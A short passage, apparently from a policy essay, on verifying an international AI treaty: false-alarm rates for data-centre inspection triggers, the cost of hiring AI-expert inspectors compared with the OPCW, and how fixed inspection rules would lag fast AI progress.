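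The trigger would have to be very accurate. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every day and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, inspectors would make 365 unnecessary visits a year, more than the OPCW makes to the chemical industry. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but more small violations would go undetected.

The pay gap between arms inspectors and AI engineers looks easier to solve than the problem of outdated inspection rules, which money would not fix. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Hiring that many AI specialists at $3 million each, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give, would take $300 million a year. That is a lot for an international agency but little for governments that consider AI a threat to their survival. If AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, a treaty whose members revised its inspection rules every five years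 would fall two to ten cycles behind. The inspectorate would need authority to change technical rules itself, and governments would have to accept inspections under rules they had not individually approved.
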